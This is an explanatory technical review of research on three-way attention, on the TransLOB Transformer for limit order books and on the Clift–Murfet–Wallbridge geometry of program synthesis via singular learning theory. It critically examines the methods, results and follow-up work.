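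They used a simpler score, $\sum_l q_l k_l k'_l$, which multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. They attribute this score to the 2019 paper, but that paper's score is a different function. For $a = b = (1,0)$ and $c = (0,1)$, the original score is 1 and the simpler one is 0. The simpler score also depends on the choice of axes. Three copies of $(1,0)$ score 1, but after a rotation by 45 degrees they score about 0.71. The original score doesn't change under rotation. They also replace the learned map $B$ with an entry-by-entry product of values. The results are therefore evidence about three-way attention in general, and only indirectly about the 2019 design.

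Theory gives a reason to expect some benefit. One example task is to decide, for each number in a sequence, whether two entries can be added to it to make a multiple of 10. In the sequence 2, 5, 3, 8 the answer is yes for the first three numbers, since $2+5+3=10$, and no for 8. Earlier work showed that such tasks are hard for a single layer of ordinary attention. Roy and colleagues prove that one three-way head can do them, using another score built from determinants. Their construction turns each number $x$ into an angle $2\pi x/10$. The cosine of the sum of three angles is largest exactly when the numbers add up to a multiple of 10. This cosine expands into products of three terms, one from each number, which a three-way score can compute.

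For the experiments, they limited the computation with sliding windows that let each token draw on 512 first keys and 32 second keys. By their count, this takes about as many operations as ordinary attention over a text of 48,000 tokens. They put three-way attention in every fourth layer of models in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and compared these models with ordinary Transformers of similar size, trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in negative log-likelihood, a measure of error, on tests of school mathematics (GSM8k), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU and MMLU-pro) and programming (MBPP). A negative number means that the model with three-way attention had the lower error.

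| Active parameters | GSM8k | MMLU | MMLU-pro | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.79% | +0.19% | −0.01% | +0.88% |
| 2 billion | −1.51% | −1.19% | −0.71% | −1.00% |
| 3.5 billion | −2.27% | −1.06% | −2.15% | −0.45% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that three-way attention improves the *scaling exponent*, the rate at which error falls as models grow. On GSM8k they estimate an exponent of 0.168 for three-way attention and 0.142 for ordinary attention. A better exponent would matter more than a fixed gain because the advantage would grow with model size. But each estimate comes from a line fitted to only three points, and part of the steeper slope comes from three-way attention doing slightly worse at the smallest size. On MMLU and MBPP, the advantage shrank between the two larger sizes. They also say that their code is still far from production use.

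A year later, Das, Gupta and Gupta removed the windows in *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026). With the second key fixed, the three-way score is an ordinary dot product between the first key and a combination of the query and the second key. Randomly chosen features can approximate the exponential of this dot product, which lets the network store all the first keys in a summary of fixed size. Only the sum over second keys remains, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length instead of the cube.

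Das and colleagues replaced the six ordinary attention layers in a 24-layer model with this version and trained both models on 15 billion tokens. The validation loss fell from 2.35 to 2.32, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 32% to 33%. They compared the models using only one random seed and one model size, so chance could account for some of the difference. Their formulas also give about 33,000 operations per pair of tokens for heads of width 64, compared with about 256 for ordinary attention. Neither language-model paper shows that three-way attention is the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

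### TransLOB

Wallbridge (2020) applied ordinary attention to finance in *Transformers for limit order books*. A *limit order book* lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a share, with the price and volume of each. The mid-price is the midpoint between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price. The task is to predict whether the average mid-price over the next $k$ steps will be higher than the current one, lower, or about the same (within 0.2%).

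TransLOB takes in the 100 most recent states of the order book. Each state consists of a price and a volume for ten levels on each side, 40 numbers in all. Five *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in time, extract patterns from these states. Each filter combines two positions, and the gap between them doubles from layer to layer, from 1 to 16, so each output of the last layer draws on 32 consecutive states. The network then applies two rounds of attention with three heads each, masked so that no state draws on later ones. A final layer gives the probabilities that the price will go up, go down or stay stable.

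Wallbridge used FI-2010, a public dataset covering five Helsinki-listed shares over ten trading days in June 2010. He used seven days for training and three for testing. The main competing model was *DeepLOB* (2018), by Zihao Zhang, Stefan Zohren and Stephen Roberts, which combines convolutions with a recurrent network, an older way of processing sequences. Wallbridge compared his results with their published figures. The F1 score in the table accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

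| Horizon $k$ | DeepLOB accuracy | TransLOB accuracy | DeepLOB F1 | TransLOB F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.47% | 87.66% | 83.40% | 88.66% |
| 20 | 74.85% | 78.78% | 72.82% | 80.65% |
| 50 | 80.51% | 88.12% | 80.35% | 88.20% |
| 100 | – | 91.62% | – | 91.61% |

These were the best published results on the dataset in March 2020, according to Wallbridge. At the longest horizon, his only comparison was a convolutional network he retrained himself, which reached 63.06%. The shortest horizon is also easier than it looks, because a model that always answered "stable" would be right about 63% of the time.

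Wallbridge acknowledged that the dataset was small, that he spent significant time tuning the model against overfitting, and that the results were notably sensitive to the random starting weights. He described no separate validation days, so it is unclear which data he used for tuning. He expected robust results on larger datasets but left that test for later. He also suggested trying higher-order attention on order books, citing the 2-simplicial paper. The work has no visible connection with Hitachi. The paper lists no affiliation, the data were public, and Wallbridge trained the model on one graphics processor through Google Colab, an online computing service.

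### How TransLOB held up

In *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) retrained fifteen models, including TransLOB and DeepLOB. They tested them on FI-2010 and on data for six American shares from July 2021 and February 2022. All fifteen performed significantly worse on the newer data, and the researchers concluded that most of the models overfit FI-2010. TransLOB was also the second slowest, at 2.4 milliseconds per prediction, which they considered potentially too slow for high-frequency trading.

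*Representation Learning of Limit Order Book* (2025) benchmarked networks on a different task, compressing an order book and reconstructing it. Models with Transformer components generally did better than the rest, but TransLOB was not outstanding, despite being among the models with the most parameters.

By October 2026 researchers in this field were comparing their work with newer models. In *Event History Over Scale*, Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026) cite TransLOB as an early Transformer for order books but do not retest it. They retrain DeepLOB on Apple shares, Bank of America shares and European electricity contracts. On Apple shares, its F1 score falls from 64% at their shortest horizon to 34% at their longest, about what random guessing would give with three equally common outcomes. The best model in the study falls from 67% to 40%. TransLOB's reported scores, by contrast,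 were highest at the longest horizon. The results aren't directly comparable because the markets, labels and time steps differ. Still, they give another reason to doubt that scores on FI-2010 carry over to other markets.

TransLOB's general approach has lasted better than its scores. The strongest models in Schaurecker and colleagues' study are also small Transformers with masked attention, and one of them adds a convolutional branch. They have 7,203 and 14,371 parameters, compared with roughly 110,000 for TransLOB in Prata and colleagues' benchmark. They process the individual orders, cancellations and trades that produce the order book, rather than snapshots of it.

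## What did Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge argue about programs and geometry?

*Program synthesis* is the problem of finding a program that produces given outputs from given inputs. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) treats this search as a problem in geometry. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge put programs into a continuous space and define a function on it that measures how wrong a program is. They argue that the shape of this function near a correct program is related to the program's complexity and to how well one can learn it from examples.

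### From a table of rules to a continuous space

A *Turing machine* is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of squares with one symbol on each, a head that sits on one square, and an internal state. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table of rules specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. This table is the machine's code.

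The paper's main example is a task called detectA, which is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. One machine for this starts in the reject state at the left end and moves right past every B. If it meets an A, it enters the accept state and stays on that square. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, the table has six rows. Each row can be filled in $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$ ways, which gives $18^6$, or about 34 million, possible codes.

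These codes are isolated points. Nothing lies between "move left" and "move right", so gradient descent, which needs small steps, can't be used on them. Clift and colleagues therefore replace every entry in the table with a probability distribution. A row might now contain "move right" with probability 0.9 and "stay" with probability 0.1. Ordinary codes are the corners of the new space $W$, where every probability is 0 or 1. For detectA, each row has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the direction, so $W$ has $6 \times 5 = 30$ dimensions. With $N$ symbols and $M$ states, $W$ has $MN(M+N)$ dimensions.

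A *universal* Turing machine takes another machine's code as input and simulates that machine. The paper uses a restricted version that handles only machines with one fixed set of symbols and states. When the code is uncertain, the universal machine draws a fresh value from an entry's distribution each time it consults that entry. This rule comes from Clift and Murfet's *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (2018). Their vector-space model of linear logic gives this behaviour when a program's input is a probability distribution.

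With fresh draws, the output probabilities are polynomials in the entries' probabilities, and the time for each step of gradient descent grows only polynomially with the length of the code. It would grow exponentially under the more obvious rule of drawing the whole code once and then running it.

Fresh draws can also produce behaviour that no ordinary code has. Clift and Murfet's *shift machine* moves a string to the left by the number of places shown on a counter and fills the gap with As. Suppose the string is BAB and the counter is equally likely to be 0 or 2. With a single draw, the result starts with B either way. In the fresh-draw model, the formula uses two independent draws of the counter. Half the time, one draw is 0 and the other is 2, so the string moves one place and the result starts with A.

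This changes what gradient descent learns. In another of Clift and Murfet's examples, an observer is almost sure that the counter was 0 and that the string was BAA, and then learns that the result starts with A. So either the counter was 2 or the first letter was A. With a single draw, gradient descent revises both beliefs. With fresh draws, it revises only the belief about the counter, because the counter counts twice and so has a larger gradient.

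### How wrong a program is

Let $q(y|x)$ be the true probability of output $y$ on input $x$, and let $p(y|x,w)$ be the probability that the uncertain code $w$ produces it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the two, averaged over inputs:

$$K(w) = \sum_x q(x) \sum_y q(y|x) \log \frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x,w)} .$$

$K$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree on every input that can occur. If each input has one right answer, $K$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the code gives that answer. A code that is right with probability 0.9 on every input has $K = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$.

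The solutions of a synthesis problem are the points where $K(w) = 0$. They include the correct ordinary codes and usually many other points. For example, the detectA machine above never reads a B in the accept state, so all five probabilities in the row for that case can change without affecting the output. Clift and colleagues give a 14-dimensional family of solutions for detectA.

The *Bayesian posterior* describes what to believe about $w$ after seeing $n$ examples. Starting from a prior $\varphi(w)$, which is uniform here, it is proportional to

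$$\varphi(w)\, e^{-nK_n(w)},$$

where $K_n$ is the version of $K$ that one computes from the examples. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates near the solutions. How it divides its weight among them depends on the shape of $K$.

### Why programs are singularities

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge argue that programs are singularities of $K$. Since $K$ is never negative, every solution is a minimum, where all the first derivatives vanish. Every solution is therefore a *critical point*, and they call a critical point with $K = 0$ a singularity of $K$. It is *degenerate* if the matrix of second derivatives isn't invertible, as happens when $K$ stays at zero in some direction. An unused row in the table provides such directions.

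The shift machine gives a case small enough to draw. Let $h$ be the probability that the counter is 2 and $k$ the probability that the first letter is A, with AB as the rest of the string. The result then starts with A with probability

$$f = (1-h)^2 k + 2h(1-h).$$

If the true probability is one half, the solutions are the points of the curve $f = \tfrac12$. At one end, the counter is certainly 0 and the first letter is equally likely to be A or B. Partway along, the first letter is certainly B and the counter is equally likely to be 0 or 2. At the other end, the first letter is certainly A and the counter is 2 with probability about 0.71. Every point on the curve is degenerate, because moving along it leaves $K$ at zero.

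The argument about first derivatives has a gap, however, because it works only in the interior of $W$. Ordinary codes are at the corners, and a lemma in the paper's appendix shows that every solution lies on the boundary if each input has one right answer. Suppose a single entry is wrong with probability $w$, and the error always spoils the output. Then $K = -\log(1-w)$, which has slope 1 at $w = 0$. The point $w = 0$ is still a minimum, because $w$ can't be negative, but it isn't a critical point.

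In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) avoid the problem by adding a tiny chance of error to both the true distribution and the model. No output then has probability zero, and $K$ grows like $w^2$ near a correct code, so the code is a critical point.

### Measuring degeneracy

*Singular learning theory* is Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many parameter values can give the same behaviour. Its central quantity is the *real log canonical threshold* (RLCT), written $\lambda$, which measures how degenerate the set of best parameters is. Formally, $-\lambda$ is the largest pole of

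$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z \varphi(w)\, dw .$$

For example, if $K = x^2 + y^2$ on the unit disc, the integral without the constant prior is $\pi/(z+1)$, which has a pole at $-1$, so $\lambda = 1$. If $K = x^2y^2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, the integral is $4/(2z+1)^2$, which has a pole at $-\tfrac12$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$.

The difference is the size of the area where the function is close to its minimum. The points with $x^2 + y^2 < 0.0001$ form a disc of area 0.0003. The points with $x^2y^2 < 0.0001$ form a cross around the two axes, and its area is about 0.22, some 700 times as large. When $\lambda$ is smaller, more parameters are nearly correct. A *regular* model has a single nondegenerate best point in $d$ dimensions, and its $\lambda$ is $d/2$.

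The RLCT $\lambda$ also governs generalisation. In Watanabe's theory, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, of about $\lambda/n$ when the number of examples $n$ is large. With 200 examples, the error is about 0.075 for $\lambda = 15$ and 0.02 for $\lambda = 4$.

Clift and colleagues connect this number with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program for a task. Their version, $\mathfrak{c}(q)$, is the smallest product $M'N'$ for which some correct machine uses only $M'$ of the $M$ available states and $N'$ of the $N$ symbols. Their theorem is

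$$\lambda \leq \tfrac{1}{2}(M+N)\,\mathfrak{c}(q).$$

It assumes that each input has one right answer, that the prior is uniform, and that the machine's symbols include all those that occur in the inputs. In the proof, a machine that uses $M'$ states and $N'$ symbols leaves all but $M'N'$ rows free. Each row has $M+N$ dimensions, and by Watanabe's theory $\lambda$ is at most half the number of dimensions that aren't free. For example, with six states and four symbols available, a solution that needs two states and three symbols gives $\lambda \leq 30$, compared with 120 for a regular model.

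The theorem only bounds $\lambda$ from above, so a small $\lambda$ doesn't imply a short program. At a corner of $W$, the proof as written supports the bound only without the factor of one half, because in one variable $K = w$ gives $\lambda = 1$, whereas $K = w^2$ gives $\tfrac12$. Murfet and Troiani's change restores the factor. For detectA, which needs both states and all three symbols, the theorem gives a bound of 15, no better than the regular value.

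### The experiments

The authors estimated $\lambda$ for detectA and for parityCheck, which, despite its name, is the task of accepting strings with equally many As and Bs. They used the No-U-Turn sampler, a version of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which is a random walk that visits each region of $W$ in proportion to its posterior probability. They varied a temperature that flattens the posterior and measured how fast the average loss rose with it. By a theorem of Watanabe's, the slope is approximately $\lambda$.

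For detectA, they drew 20,000 samples for each of four datasets of 200 strings, and for parityCheck, they drew 2,000 samples for each of three datasets of 100 strings. The two estimates for detectA come from two temperature settings.

| Task | Longest string | Estimated $\lambda$ | Regular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| detectA | 7 | 8.1, 6.5 | 15 |
| detectA | 8 | 4.6, 4.4 | 15 |
| detectA | 9 | 5.3, 4.0 | 15 |
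| detectA | 10 | 3.2, 3.4 | 15 |
| parityCheck | 5 | 4.4 | 120 |
| parityCheck | 6 | 4.0 | 120 |
| parityCheck | 7 | 3.9 | 120 |

All the estimates are far below the regular values, as expected for degenerate solutions. But they are rough, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.5 for detectA, and the authors say accurate estimates would need much longer chains.

The estimates also fall as the strings get longer, which is suspicious because the true $\lambda$ can't fall. Extra test strings can only make it harder for a machine to be nearly correct. One likely reason for the detectA figures is that long random strings almost always contain an A. At lengths 4 to 10, only about 2% don't, or three or four in a dataset of 200, so the sampler had very little data to rule out machines that accept everything.

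The sampling found working machines for detectA, including one that differs from the obvious design. But with six rows in the table, this is little evidence about whether the method could find a program of useful length. The authors also did not measure generalisation error or compare short and long solutions to the same problem, so the experiments did not test the claims about complexity.

### Programs as phases

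A magnetic memory that stores a 0 moves constantly among a huge number of similar physical configurations, all of which we read as 0. Physicists call a stable collection of this kind a *phase*. Clift and colleagues propose that a program is also a phase, meaning a region of $W$ around a code rather than the single point.

The posterior has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the probability of each configuration at a fixed temperature. Here $nK_n(w)$ plays the role of energy. The probability of a region depends on its energy and on how much room it has, and the *free energy* combines the two:

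$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n ,$$

where $L$ is the loss per example at the centre of the region. The posterior favours the region with the lowest $F$.

This can produce phase transitions. Suppose a simple but slightly wrong machine has $\lambda = 2$, and a correct but more complex one has $\lambda = 6$ and a loss lower by 0.05 per example. The simple machine has the lower free energy up to about 500 examples, where $0.05\,n = 4 \log n$, and the correct machine has the lower free energy after that.

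Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge suggest that regions like the simple machine's, which they call "siren minima", explain why searches for programs so often get stuck. More examples would help, and so might a universal machine with built-in subroutines, which would change the geometry, but they tested neither idea. The formulas match those in physics, but the noise in $W$ consists of errors in reading a code, and they don't derive it from the behaviour of any real memory.

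### What followed

The lecture slides *Algorithms as Phases* (Murfet, 2023) list Thomas Waring's 2021 master's thesis from the University of Melbourne, "Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and semantics". Waring describes the thesis as applying singular learning theory to program synthesis, using Turing machines. He has since begun a PhD in Rome, with Ehrhard, a founder of differential linear logic, as a provisional supervisor.

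Murfet and Troiani went further and asked what the geometry reveals about how a program works. Starting from a correct machine, they let $w_i$ be the probability of one particular misreading of the code. They then count the individual look-ups at which this misreading would spoil the answer on input $x$, and call the number $g_i(x)$. For small errors, the probability of a wrong answer is about $\sum_i g_i(x)\,w_i$. Near the machine, $K$ behaves like the average square of this probability, up to constant factors:

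$$H(w) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

The machine is therefore nondegenerate exactly when the functions $g_i$ are linearly independent, so that each possible misreading has its own pattern of effects. If a machine handles two kinds of input with separate rows of its table, no input depends on both sets of rows, so the mixed second derivatives between the two sets are zero. If $d$ kinds of misreading may occur and a machine can correct up to $C$ misreadings, then $\lambda \leq d/(2(C+1))$. These kinds must exclude some errors, since no machine can correct a mistake in its final step.

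Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different geometry, and the posterior can give more weight to one than the other. But the geometry also depends on the universal machine, the rule for uncertain codes and the number of steps. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that there is no general definition of a program's "internal structure", so they support their broader claim with examples. They add that smaller terms in the free energy, and not only $\lambda$, may matter for program synthesis.

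Neural networks are singular models too, and Murfet and others have applied the theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They look for phase transitions in training and estimate $\lambda$ near a network's current parameters, hoping to learn how its internal structure develops. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan (2024) interviewed Murfet about this programme, its possible benefits for alignment, and whether it might also make AI more capable. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Liam Carroll describes a Melbourne master's thesis that demonstrated phase transitions in small neural networks, and a grant to explain the theory on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety.

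Wallbridge's known papers, none later than March 2021, and his staff pages contain no statement about AI safety. The closest is the opening line of "Geometry of Program Synthesis", where Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge call efficient learning of arbitrary computable functions a likely prerequisite for "truly intelligent systems". That line is about the abilities AI would need and doesn't mention risk.
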